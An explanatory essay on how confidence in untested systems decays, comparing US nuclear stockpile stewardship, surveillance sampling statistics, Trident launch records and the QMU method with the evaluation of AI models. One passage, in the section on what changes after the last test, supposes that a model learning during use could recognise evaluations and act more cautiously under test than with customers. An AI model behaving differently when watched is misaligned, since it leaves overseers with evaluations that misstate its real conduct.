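# How confidence in complex systems falls when they are no longer tested

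## What a test shows and what is lost when testing stops

A full-system test runs a whole system at its intended job. Engineers also test parts separately and simulate the whole on a computer, which is usually safer and costs less. For some systems, only these substitutes remain. The United States last exploded a nuclear warhead in September 1992 and still relies on its warheads today. An AI model in public use can end up in a similar position. A laboratory tests one version with one set of tools, and months later customers are using another version with other tools, or the test has become so easy that a good score means little. For both warheads and AI models, somebody has to judge how far old results still justify trust in the current system.

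A technician can measure the battery of a hospital's standby diesel generator, sample its fuel and trace its wiring, and an engineer can calculate whether it has enough power for the lifts and operating theatres. Each check covers only a problem that somebody thought to look for. Starting the generator and running the whole building on it tests for those problems and for others nobody anticipated. The exhaust may heat a cable that was cool at every inspection, or the switch that takes the building off the grid may stick. The system can fail even when every part passes its own test, because the fault can lie in how the parts affect one another. A fault that goes unnoticed until somebody tests or needs the system is called a hidden failure, and a full-system test is particularly useful because it can reveal hidden failures nobody was looking for.

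Full tests have limits too. Starting the generator once on a mild afternoon doesn't show how it will behave in a hard frost, whereas an engineer can simulate a thousand winters. A failure can also be hard to trace when everything was running at once. And testing a warhead or missile destroys it, so the result can only be used to judge the others in the stockpile.

### Reliability and confidence

Reliability is the probability that a system works when called on, under stated conditions. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the system. Suppose the hospital tested its generator every month for five years, and it started all sixty times. That record supports the claim that the generator will start at least 95% of the time. Then the maintenance contract lapses, and nobody starts the generator for six years.

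The generator may be as reliable as it always was, or its fuel may have turned to sludge so that it will not start at all. The owner cannot tell which. The sixty good starts are evidence about the generator as it was six years ago. An engineer who would have certified a reliability of nineteen in twenty then should certify a lower figure now, even though nobody has found anything wrong.

Reliability and confidence can also change independently in other ways. If a technician opens the tank and finds the sludge, the hospital's estimate of the generator's reliability drops sharply, but the hospital knows far more about the generator than it did the day before. Until then, the hidden failure had lowered the generator's reliability without affecting anyone's confidence. So "no full test since 1992" describes the evidence about the warheads and doesn't imply that any of them has got worse. "Nothing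 has gone wrong since 1992" isn't evidence that they still work, because nobody has set one off in that time.

### How the United States stopped testing

The United States conducted its first nuclear test on 16 July 1945 and its last on 23 September 1992. The Arms Control Association counts 1,030 tests in *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, while the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), has 1,054. The lower number comes from a 1994 edition of the official list and leaves out 24 tests that the United States carried out jointly with Britain.

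In the 1980s the United States ran between 11 and 18 tests of its own each year, so the weapon laboratories saw a full-scale result every few weeks. Probably only a small share of these tests checked old warheads. The Arms Control Association says the overwhelming majority of tests by all nations were for developing weapons or measuring their effects. If the American programme followed that pattern, then when testing ended in 1992 the laboratories mainly lost regular comparisons of designers' predictions with a real explosion and, to a much lesser extent, routine tests of warheads sampled from the stockpile.

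President Eisenhower announced an earlier moratorium on nuclear testing in October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also stop, and both countries were testing again by September 1961. The present pause has lasted more than ten times as long. In 1992 Congress passed, and President George H. W. Bush signed, an amendment that established a temporary moratorium and barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. Several have done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and under the amendment's wording this lifts the ban. Successive presidents have since continued the moratorium as policy, though President Trump put it in doubt in October 2025 when he spoke of resuming tests.

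Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced nuclear explosive testing, has maintained US warheads since 1993. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, runs it. The U.S. Code's chapter *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* gives the programme two aims: to keep the stockpile safe, secure and reliable without underground tests, and to preserve the country's competence in designing, making and judging warheads. Staff regularly withdraw sample warheads from service, inspect them and test their parts, a routine known as surveillance. They also refurbish what wears out, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulate the rest. Each year the laboratory directors and the military commander assess the result. Frank Rose, a former NNSA deputy, told Axios for *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) that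 the government had been able to vouch for the arsenal every year since the late 1990s. These assurances come from the people responsible for the weapons, and no full test has ever checked one of them.

### What still gets tested

The moratorium applies only to nuclear explosions, and most of a nuclear weapon system lies outside it.

The Air Force still flight-tests its missiles. On 17 November 2026 it launched an unarmed Minuteman III, its land-based intercontinental missile, from California. The Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026) described the launch as a routine test scheduled years earlier, and London Business News' *US tests nuclear missile launch system* counted it as the third of the year. Two officers aboard a Navy aircraft sent the launch command, so the flight tested the back-up command link as well as the rocket motors. In the March launch,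 the missile carried two test re-entry vehicles, the shells that bring warheads down through the atmosphere, to a target in the Marshall Islands. The Air Force has made more than 300 of these launches, whereas the warheads have had no full-scale tests since 1992. It headed its November release with the words "verifies system reliability", but the release contained no measured result, as The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Test-Launches Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM* (2026) pointed out. Even a perfect flight would not show how the nuclear part of a warhead would perform.

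The components that arm, fuze and fire the warhead are non-nuclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), Sandia National Laboratories designs them, along with power sources and radiation-hardened electronics, and a plant in Kansas City manufactures many of them. Engineers can test these parts much as they would aircraft parts. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the research reactors and other facilities available for examining weapons in the environments they could meet in storage, flight and detonation.

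That leaves the nuclear package. In its first stage high explosives squeeze the pit, a plutonium core, until a runaway chain reaction starts, and the energy released sets off the second stage. Scientists now study this sequence in separate pieces:

- In hydrodynamic experiments they put a stand-in for plutonium under so much pressure and shock that it begins to flow like a liquid. The stand-in cannot sustain a chain reaction.
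- In subcritical experiments they compress real plutonium with high explosives, as in a weapon, but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by May 2024, and the NNSA wants to reach about three a year by the end of the decade.
- In high-energy-density experiments they use lasers and pulsed-power machines to reproduce the extreme temperatures and pressures of a working weapon in a laboratory.

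No experiment covers the whole sequence. Scientists use computer models to cover the gaps between the pieces, and they check those models against new experiments and the records of the tests before 1992. Nobody can now test the stage in which the parts of the package act on one another at full power. The generator failed its imagined test at a similar point, where parts meet.

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). This does not indicate that the United States has resumed its own nuclear testing.

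### What changes after the last test

A test result can become outdated when any of four things changes: the system, the conditions in which it is used, how well the test measures what it is meant to measure, or the people who interpret the result.

A warhead's materials age in storage, and some components need regular replacement, including its tritium, a relatively short-lived radioactive form of hydrogen. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, acknowledged that "much of the stockpile has aged without comprehensive refurbishment". But every new part installed during refurbishment makes a warhead differ from the one tested in Nevada. The statute therefore requires that any change be "well understood and certifiable" without a return to underground testing.

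The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how it responds, do not corrode in storage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process for a language model, in which developers train it, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Updates come in discrete steps, and on this account an evaluation stays valid until the next one. This is true of the weights, but customers use a served system, which combines a model with its standing instructions, filters, tools and the routing that decides which model handles a request. A company can change any of these in an afternoon without changing the weights, so an evaluation of the served system can become outdated between updates to the model. The essay acknowledges that outsiders learn little about how often developers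 update their models. It also considers future models that keep learning from their users, whose weights would change daily. As of January 2026, the most advanced systems did not yet do this at scale.

The conditions in which a system is used can change even when the system does not. The NNSA is preparing one warhead, the W87-1, for the new Sentinel missile and another, the W80-4, for a new air-launched cruise missile. A new missile can expose a warhead to different vibration, heat and shock on the way to the target, and a nuclear test from the 1980s did not test the warhead under those conditions. For an AI model, the larger change comes from users and developers learning to get more out of it. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training, and it tends to improve after release. Someone who tested a model in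 January only by asking it questions may find in June that the same weights, given a web browser, a memory and a few hours to work, can finish tasks that had seemed out of reach.

People who worry about an old warhead mostly fear that it will do less than its test showed. With an AI model, people often fear that it can do more than an old test showed, especially if the test was for dangerous abilities.

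Data from past tests also become less useful as a standard over time. The Department of Energy's 2015 list of tests corrected coordinates and elevations that earlier editions had given wrongly, and some of its other data reflect newer analyses by the laboratories. Those corrections are small. It is more serious that scientists in 1970 or 1985 recorded what they needed with the instruments they had, and a modern computer model may need a measurement that nobody took. Congress has also told the Secretary of Energy to develop criteria for judging whether the scientific tools that replace tests give "an adequate degree of certainty".

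AI tests lose their usefulness faster. Questions leak into training data, and once every strong model scores near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also describes how a model that learns during use could come to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary customers. Even an accurate evaluation would then overstate how cautious the model is in ordinary use.

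A designer who was thirty at the last US nuclear test turned sixty-four in 2026, and that generation has skills that nobody wrote down. Staff numbers are a poor guide to how much of this skill has been lost. Defense Daily's *GAO* article of October 2026 reported that the NNSA's federal workforce had fallen from 1,991 to 1,755 in little over a year, but federal staff oversee the work, and the designers are among some 59,000 contractor employees. AI testing has a similar problem over a shorter period. A team may publish a score without reporting how many attempts the model had, which answers the graders argued over, or how the team set up the harness, the software that gave the model its tasks, tools and memory. Once that team has moved on, readers may have little idea of what the score measured.

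### Constant use is not a test

The most obvious difference between AI models and warheads is that people use the models all day. A fault in everyday tasks is likely to show within hours of release, and a year of heavy use without reported problems is some evidence that a model handles ordinary work. A warhead's year in a bunker without incident is no evidence that it would work. But a model's customers do not run controlled trials. They rarely record whether an answer was right, most never attempt the dangerous tasks that worry evaluators, and only the company holds the full logs. Heavy use therefore supports confidence in a model's common behaviour but provides little evidence about its rare or forbidden behaviour.

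Each warhead of a given type has its own history of manufacture and storage, so an assessor has to reason from the one tested to the ones remaining. Two copies of an AI model's weights are identical, so a result for one holds for the other as long as the settings match. An AI test is also easier to repeat. Repeating a warhead test would take a decision by the President, whereas an evaluator can rerun an AI test this week if the company still offers the exact version and settings behind the published result.

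## Calculating what old test results still support

The hospital's sixty good starts supported a claim of at least 95% reliability. To check that, suppose the generator fails to start with probability p and that each start is independent of the others. The chance of n good starts in a row is then (1 − p)^n. An engineer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a fluke, which by convention means a result with a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

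p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 59 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the generator's failure probability is 4.95%, and after 60 it is 4.87%. If the true probability were higher than the bound, fewer than one in twenty such test series would have no failures. Beyond about thirty tests, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of tests. The bound is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

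The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the test record, not a best guess. Someone who has watched sixty good starts would expect the generator to fail less than one time in twenty, but the record doesn't rule out a rate that high. One failure in 59 tests raises the bound to 7.8%, and the engineer would then need a total of 93 tests, with no second failure, to bring it back to 5%.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real demands. Sixty starts on mild afternoons are more like one repeated test than sixty different ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

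### Giving old tests less weight

An assessor can allow for age by reducing each test's weight by a fixed percentage every year. At 10% a year, a test from ten years ago counts as 0.9^10, or 0.35 of a test. Fifty-nine clean tests from that year count as about 21, and the upper bound on the probability of failure rises from 5% to 13.6%. At the same discount, the hospital's sixty monthly starts, the last of them six years ago, now count as about 25, so the engineer should certify 89% reliability instead of the 95% on the old certificate.

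The answer depends heavily on the rate. The table shows what 59 clean tests, all from one year, still support after ten years and after 34 years, the time since the last US nuclear test.

| Weight lost each year | Worth after 10 years | Upper bound | Worth after 34 years | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59 tests | 5.0% | 59 tests | 5.0% |
| 2% | 48 tests | 6.0% | 30 tests | 9.6% |
| 5% | 35 tests | 8.1% | 10 tests | 25% |
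| 10% | 21 tests | 13.6% | 1.6 tests | 84% |

Someone has to choose the row without help from the test record. A discount lowers only confidence, so an engineer who expects the fuel to turn to sludge needs a separate model of the fuel.

Bayesian statisticians call this kind of discounting a power prior. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a distribution of belief about an unknown quantity, and updates it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), a paper on software for planning clinical trials, credits the power prior to Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. They raised the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀, which ranges from 0, where the old data are ignored, to 1, where they count in full. For n clean tests the likelihood is (1 − p)^n, so raising it to the power a₀ gives (1 − p)^(a₀n), the likelihood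 of a₀n clean tests. Discounting old tests by 10% a year for ten years is therefore the same as using a power prior with a₀ of about 0.35. Each set of old data can have its own a₀, so an assessor can give more weight to tests from 1991 than to tests from 1975.

For more than twenty years nobody had a formula for the best a₀. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived one, taking "best" to mean the smallest expected penalty when the discounted data are used to predict new results. The formula is

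a₀ = d / (2N₀D + d)

where N₀ is the number of old tests, d is the number of unknown quantities (one, for a pass-or-fail test), and D measures how far the old and current systems differ, per test. Suppose a device used to fail 2% of the time and now fails 5% of the time. D is then about 0.012, and 59 old tests are worth 24 new ones. A thousand old tests would be worth only 39 or 40, and no number of them could be worth more than about 41, or d/(2D). Piling up old results stops helping once the system has changed.

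D is hard to calculate because it depends on the current failure rate, which is what the assessor wanted to learn. Reznik shows that a rough value is good enough, since doubling the best a₀ reduces accuracy very little. But even an order-of-magnitude estimate of how much a warhead or an AI service has changed requires engineering judgement.

New tests help less than one would expect in choosing how much weight to give old results. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that estimate this weight from the data. When old and new results conflict, the estimated weight can fall to almost nothing, but perfect agreement raises it only slightly. If an analyst starts by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average is 0.5, and unlimited data in perfect agreement raise it only to 0.6. This is because two data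 sets provide a single comparison, however many tests each contains, and without new tests there is no comparison at all. Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing the weight from outside knowledge of how similar the data sets are, so engineers still have to judge that similarity themselves.

### Faults that wait for the next test

Regular testing also limits how long a hidden failure can last. Suppose a valve that stays shut except in an emergency develops faults at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours and repairs any faults. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The average probability that the valve will fail to open when needed is therefore about λT/2, as long as λT is small.

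With λ at one fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), that comes to 0.44%. For the same valve tested every five years, it is 2.2%. Both figures are averages over the interval between tests. The probability is close to zero immediately after a test and rises to about λT, twice the average, just before the next one.

If nobody ever tests the valve again, there is no test cycle over which to average its probability of failure. The probability that it has failed after t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. For this valve, that probability reaches 26% after 34 years. To show with 95% confidence that λ is no higher than one failure per million hours, an operator needs about three million valve-hours without a fault, or some 340 valves observed for a year.

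The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test finds nine faults in ten, and the tenth appears only when the whole plant runs at full power, which nobody has tried for 34 years. The faults that the test covers contribute an average of 0.39% to the failure probability. The others now contribute 2.9%, more than seven times as much, although they arise only one-ninth as often. Testing the parts more often would hardly change the total. The nuclear package of a warhead has the same problem, though nobody has published a rate to put into the formula.

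### How many warheads to take apart

An inspector with a stock of identical devices can open only a few of them. If a share p of the stock has a defect, a random sample of N devices includes at least one defective device with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the zero-failure formula rearranged. Bierbaum, Hamada and Robertson (2011), in *Surveillance Metrics Sensitivity Study*, applied it to the US stockpile on behalf of the three weapon laboratories. For a defect in 10% of a large stock, 22 samples give a 90% chance of including a defective device, and 11 samples give 69%. For a defect in 1% of the stock, the same 90% chance requires 230 samples.

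The published size of the American programme fits these numbers. Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, from the early 2000s, reported that staff withdrew 11 weapons of each of nine types at random every year. Bill Norris, who managed the work, explained that if 10% of the weapons have a defect, there is a 90% chance that one of them will be in the sample every two years. Two years of sampling at that rate gives 22 weapons. GAO's *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996) gave the requirement as 40 to 44 weapons of each type over four years, or 10 to 11 a year. *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero* (Fernandez, 2011), a set of Sandia slides, calls the standard "90-10-3", meaning 90% confidence of finding, in under three years, a defect present in 10% of the stockpile.

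This standard is for finding faults and doesn't certify that 90% of the warheads work. Bierbaum and colleagues caution that their measures gauge the adequacy of surveillance, not the performance of the weapons. Norris claimed only that the sample would include a weapon with the defect, not that staff would find the defect. If a test detects a given defect half the time, 22 samples give a 68% chance of finding it, and 45 are needed to get back to 90%. Increasing the sample size doesn't help if the tests cannot detect the defect at all.

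Different tests also detect different defects. Of the 11 weapons withdrawn each year, typically eight went to a laboratory and at least three flew on aircraft or missiles with their nuclear parts removed. A defect that appears only in flight could therefore be found in as few as three tests a year. If it affects 10% of the weapons, six flights in two years have a 47% chance of including one. The Department of Energy (DOE) accepted a weaker standard for these defects. Its officials told GAO that three flights a year gave a 90% chance of discovering a flight-only defect present in 18% of the weapons, which fits 12 flights over four years. In 1992 they cut the plan for land-based missile warheads to two flights a year and put the new threshold at 22%. The formula gives 25% for eight flights over four years, so the cut weakened detection somewhat more than the officials' figure suggests.

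For some parts the samples are much smaller. The department planned to take apart one pit of each warhead type a year. At that pace, collecting 22 pits of one type takes 22 years, and by then the earliest results are about two decades old.

GAO also reported that between 1992 and 1995 the department flew three W88 submarine-missile warheads from the stockpile, out of twelve planned. Officials explained that missed tests lower their confidence in a weapon's assigned reliability but don't change the figure itself, because only a finding can do that. They could not say how much their confidence falls. For the flights, the formula can be used to calculate the loss. Twelve flights would have had a 90% chance of including a defect present in about 18% of the warheads. With three flights, the defect would have to be in 54% of them for the same chance. The officials were not worried about the W88,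 because they had tested many newly made ones that had never entered the stockpile. Those tests are good evidence about design and manufacture, but they provide little evidence about the effects of storage and handling, which the missing flights were partly meant to check.

Analysts must also choose how long a sample should count. Bierbaum and colleagues discard samples past a certain age and recommend a window of three to five years, because new defects can appear quickly. Reznik found that giving all the old data a reduced weight predicts better than keeping only some of it. But his comparison assumes that every old test is equally out of date. Someone looking for a defect that appeared last year has good reason to ignore a sample from eight years ago.

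The calculation needs a correction for small stocks because inspectors don't return a dismantled warhead before choosing the next. Each sound unit they remove makes the next one slightly more likely to be defective. In a stock of 100 with ten defective units, 20 samples are enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Darby, in *Sample sizes for confidence limits for reliability*, found that one technique in use at Sandia gave sample sizes that were too small, an error that matters mainly for small stocks. Fernandez argued more broadly that the surveillance method breaks down as the stockpile declines and whole weapon systems and sub-groups disappear from it. He called 90-10-3 inefficient and proposed choosing the mix of flight, laboratory and component tests by how much each reduces risk. His slides list the historical detection rate of each kind of test among the things still to be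 determined.

### What long use without failure can prove

Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible number of tests will do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took the requirement for critical equipment in airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and asked what a clean record could contribute. They modelled an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

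t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in eleven of running another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. An observer with prior beliefs can do better, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of a million failure-free hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

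Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem. In one command-and-control system, running the program about twelve times as long, and fixing the faults found, raised its estimated time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that caused the most frequent failures showed up first. Each later fault took longer to find, and fixing it removed less of the risk.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long the testing would take. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, a single test unit would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand units running at once, it would take 114 years. Speeding up the tests helps only when the system handles infrequent inputs. If each trial took a tenth of a second, a system that handles one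 input a month could show the same reliability in 16 days, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

The limit depends on the claim as well as on the system. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had only shown how much failure-free operation a given claim needs. They added that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts now centre on whether the test software and the rule for marking answers can be trusted. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

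The same arithmetic applies to an AI service. Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 requests and see no dangerous answers. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then 0.03%. If the service handles a million requests of that kind a day, it could give 300 dangerous answers daily and still be within the bound. The bound holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of what users send. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in general. They wrote that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another.

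Later researchers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from modest prior beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) presents such worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

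An assessor might be able to defend even odds that a program has no fault, but be unwilling to guess how often it would fail if it had one. The assessor can try every possible failure rate for the faulty case and keep the most pessimistic result. After any long period without failure, the chance of another of equal length is then at least 83%, compared with 50% for the observer with no opinion. For a failure-free period ten times as long as the first, the chance is at least 60%, compared with 9%. The figure never drops below the initial 50%, however far ahead the assessor looks.

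Nearly all of that gain comes from the even odds, which somebody has to justify. An engineer might be able to do so for a short program with a formal proof, although Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. An assessor would struggle to defend even odds for a large language model, since users see it make mistakes every day. A warhead that was free of faults in 1992 could have developed some since, because its materials have aged.

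### Which launches belong in the count

Judgments of the Trident II missile's reliability can depend heavily on which tests are counted. The missile has a long record, and Exchange Monitor's *Navy completes four test flights of unarmed Trident II* notes that both American and British submarines carry it. In June 2016, a missile fired from the British submarine HMS Vengeance went off course. In the next British test, in January 2024, a missile fired from HMS Vanguard fell into the sea near the submarine. The British government said the 2024 failure was specific to that event and had no implications for the wider Trident system.

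The American announcements count successes. Defense Daily's *Two Trident II D-5 Missiles Launched, Making 122 Successful Tests* quoted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, as reporting 122 "consecutive" successful tests in 19 years. Monch's *167 Successful Launches Since 1989* counted from the completion of the design, which leaves out earlier development flights. A US Navy release, *Successful Trident II D5 Life Extension (D5LE) Launches Demonstrate Continued Readiness* (Crew-Kelly, 2025), reported 197 "total successful" flights after four more launches in September 2025. A total of successes can keep rising even if some launches fail, so calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of launches.

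This calculation assumes that the two British failures are the only ones to set against the 197 successes. Excluding them because their causes lay outside the missile leaves 197 launches without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure probability. Including them gives two failures in 199 launches and an upper bound of 3.1%. Either figure is respectable for a large missile. Counting only the last two British launches gives two failures out of two and, at the same confidence level, a failure probability of at least 22%.

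There is a case for each choice. Both navies use the same type of missile, so someone assessing the missile should pool both navies' launches. Someone assessing the British deterrent also cares about the submarine, crew and launch procedures, which a test flight checks too. According to Monch, one purpose of such a launch is to certify the submarine and crew for patrol. But anyone who singles out two launches because they failed will get an alarming number from almost any long record.

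A power prior can give test results partial weight, between ignoring them and counting them in full. The calculation starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, then counts the two British failures in full and varies the weight of the 197 successes.

| Weight given to the 197 successes | Estimated chance that the next British launch fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
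| 0 | 75% |

The 75% figure comes from two launches and an assessor who started with no opinion, so it should not be taken as a forecast. The choice between 1.5% and 13% is harder to dismiss. It depends on what went wrong in 2016 and 2024, and the public has no detailed account of either failure.

The total also combines flights of different versions of the missile. The September 2025 flights used the life-extended model, which Monch says has modernised electronics and upgraded avionics. A fault in the new electronics could not have appeared in the older flights, so only launches of the new model count in full as tests of those electronics. The older flights are still good evidence for the parts that stayed the same.

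## Measuring the remaining room for error without a full test

Counting good results works for the Trident missile, because the navies keep launching it, but not for a warhead's nuclear package. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) concluded that the record of past explosions is too limited for confident statistics about how a warhead functions, and would remain so even if testing resumed. In many tests the instruments recorded mostly overall results, such as yield (the energy released), and few details of the steps that led to them.

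The weapon laboratories therefore estimate how far each step of a warhead's operation is from failing. They compare that distance, the margin (M), with the possible error in it, the uncertainty (U). The method is called Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties, or QMU. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear packages, began developing it in 2001. In 2006, GAO reported that the NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal way of assessing and certifying warheads without nuclear tests. Congress then asked the National Academies for an independent review. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009) called the method "sound and valuable" but found serious unsolved problems in how the laboratories estimated and combined uncertainties.

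### From a threshold to a ratio

*National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) presents QMU as an adaptation of standard engineering practice, such as designing a bridge to hold more than its heaviest expected load. Goodwin and Juzaitis managed weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos and drafted the paper in 2003.

Experts begin by following the warhead's operation from start to finish, picking out the points where it could fail and choosing a quantity to measure or calculate at each one. The range of acceptable values for each quantity is called a performance gate. In a 2003 *Los Alamos Science* article quoted by the National Academies, Sharp and Wood-Schultz describe gates as "high-level indicators of some aspect of the system's operation". Los Alamos derived its gates from the sequence of events in an explosion. Livermore started from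 credible failure modes, such as corroded metal, a redesigned part or extreme conditions on the way to the target, and put them on a watch list.

Each gate needs a minimum, which engineers call a cliff because performance often collapses below it. Eardley and colleagues use a petrol engine as an example. Once the spark is strong enough to ignite the fuel, a stronger one hardly changes the energy the cylinder delivers. If the spark is slightly too weak, the cylinder doesn't fire. Close to the minimum, whether it fires can depend on the temperature or the fuel mixture.

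Engineers can find the minimum for a detonator by testing many of them. For the nuclear package, analysts estimate both the minimum and the expected performance with computer simulations, which they check against old nuclear tests and current experiments. They then estimate how far the real performance could fall below the prediction and how far the real minimum could be above its estimate, and U covers both errors.

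The National Academies use the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the uncertainty (U) is 15 volts, so M/U is 3.3. At worst, the system supplies 140 volts to a detonator that needs 105, which leaves 35 volts to spare.

A ratio above 1 means some margin would remain even if every error were as large as it could be in the wrong direction. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because U is itself an estimate. When JASON reviewed the method in 2004, most of the failure modes the laboratories had identified and studied had ratios between 2 and 10. One component's ratio was too low, and the laboratories adopted a design change that would raise it but slightly lower the ratio of another part.

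### Combining several errors

U usually has more than two sources, and the rule for combining them can decide whether a part passes. Suppose a simulation puts a part's performance 4 units above its minimum. The possible errors are 2 units from a poorly known material property, 1.5 from the simulation and 1 from variation in manufacture. Adding them gives U = 4.5 and M/U = 0.89, so the part fails. If the errors are independent, an analyst can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4 + 2.25 + 1), or about 2.7. M/U is then 1.5, so the part passes.

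Direct addition is justified when the three figures are outer limits and the assessor wants to cover the worst case, or when the errors have a common cause and move together. The square-root rule works because independent errors seldom all reach their extremes in the same direction at once. Using it requires evidence that the errors are independent, and every figure must have the same meaning, such as one standard deviation. Eardley and colleagues describe the square-root rule as customary for independent errors and direct addition as more conservative. Both rules also assume that a small change in an input produces a proportional change in the result, which does not hold near a cliff.

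Real errors can lie between the two cases. For example, simulations may rely on the same poor measurement that makes the material property uncertain. An analyst would then add the simulation and material-property errors to get 3.5 and combine that total with the independent manufacturing error.

| How the errors behave | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| All three can reach their limits together | 4.5 | 0.89 |
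| The first two move together, the third is independent | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| All three are independent | 2.7 | 1.5 |

If the figures are standard deviations and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then U² = 7.25 + 13ρ, and the part passes only if ρ is below 0.67. Few assessors could defend an estimate of ρ that precise for errors in simulating a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the 2009 review, says that combining the errors would need further work even if analysts had a figure for each one. It also says that analysts often cannot assign probabilities to errors that come from missing knowledge and can only bound them. Adding such errors directly is safer, although it can fail a sound part.

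### Why the ratio is not a probability of failure

The chance of failure at a ratio of 1.5 depends on how U is defined. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that performance falls below the minimum is about 7% when U is one standard deviation and 0.13% when U is two. In the 2007 annual assessment, according to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations and Livermore at one. They also defined the minimum performance differently for one important gate. The reviewers called such inconsistencies "unnecessary and confusing" and asked for common definitions.

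The shape of the distribution matters even more. With a normal distribution and U at one standard deviation, a ratio of 3 leaves a 0.13% chance of failure. Eardley and colleagues give the ratio in this case as 2, because they subtract U from the margin before dividing. They warn that a distribution with long tails, in which extreme errors are more likely, requires a far higher ratio. They describe the tail in everyday terms as the chance that something is "broken". Their example is the Lorentzian, which looks much like a bell curve near its centre. If U is the half-width of that curve at half its height, a ratio of 3 leaves a 10% chance of failure. Reducing the chance to 0.13% would take a ratio of about 236.

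*Quantification of margins and uncertainties* (Wallstrom, 2011) compares QMU with a full probability model. If errors have strict limits, QMU confidence corresponds to a reliability of exactly one. If the error distributions have long tails, which Wallstrom considers more realistic, QMU confidence is not always a good guide to reliability.

The ratio also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies describe two imaginary stocks of devices, each with a "90%" rating. In the first, loose manufacturing makes one device in ten fail, so using two gives a 99% chance that at least one works. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but there is a 10% chance that scientists have a material property wrong and no device works. Using more devices from this stock doesn't raise the chance of success above 90%. The reviewers recommended that the laboratories look into reporting reliability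 (how often devices should work) separately from confidence (how sure the experts are of that frequency).

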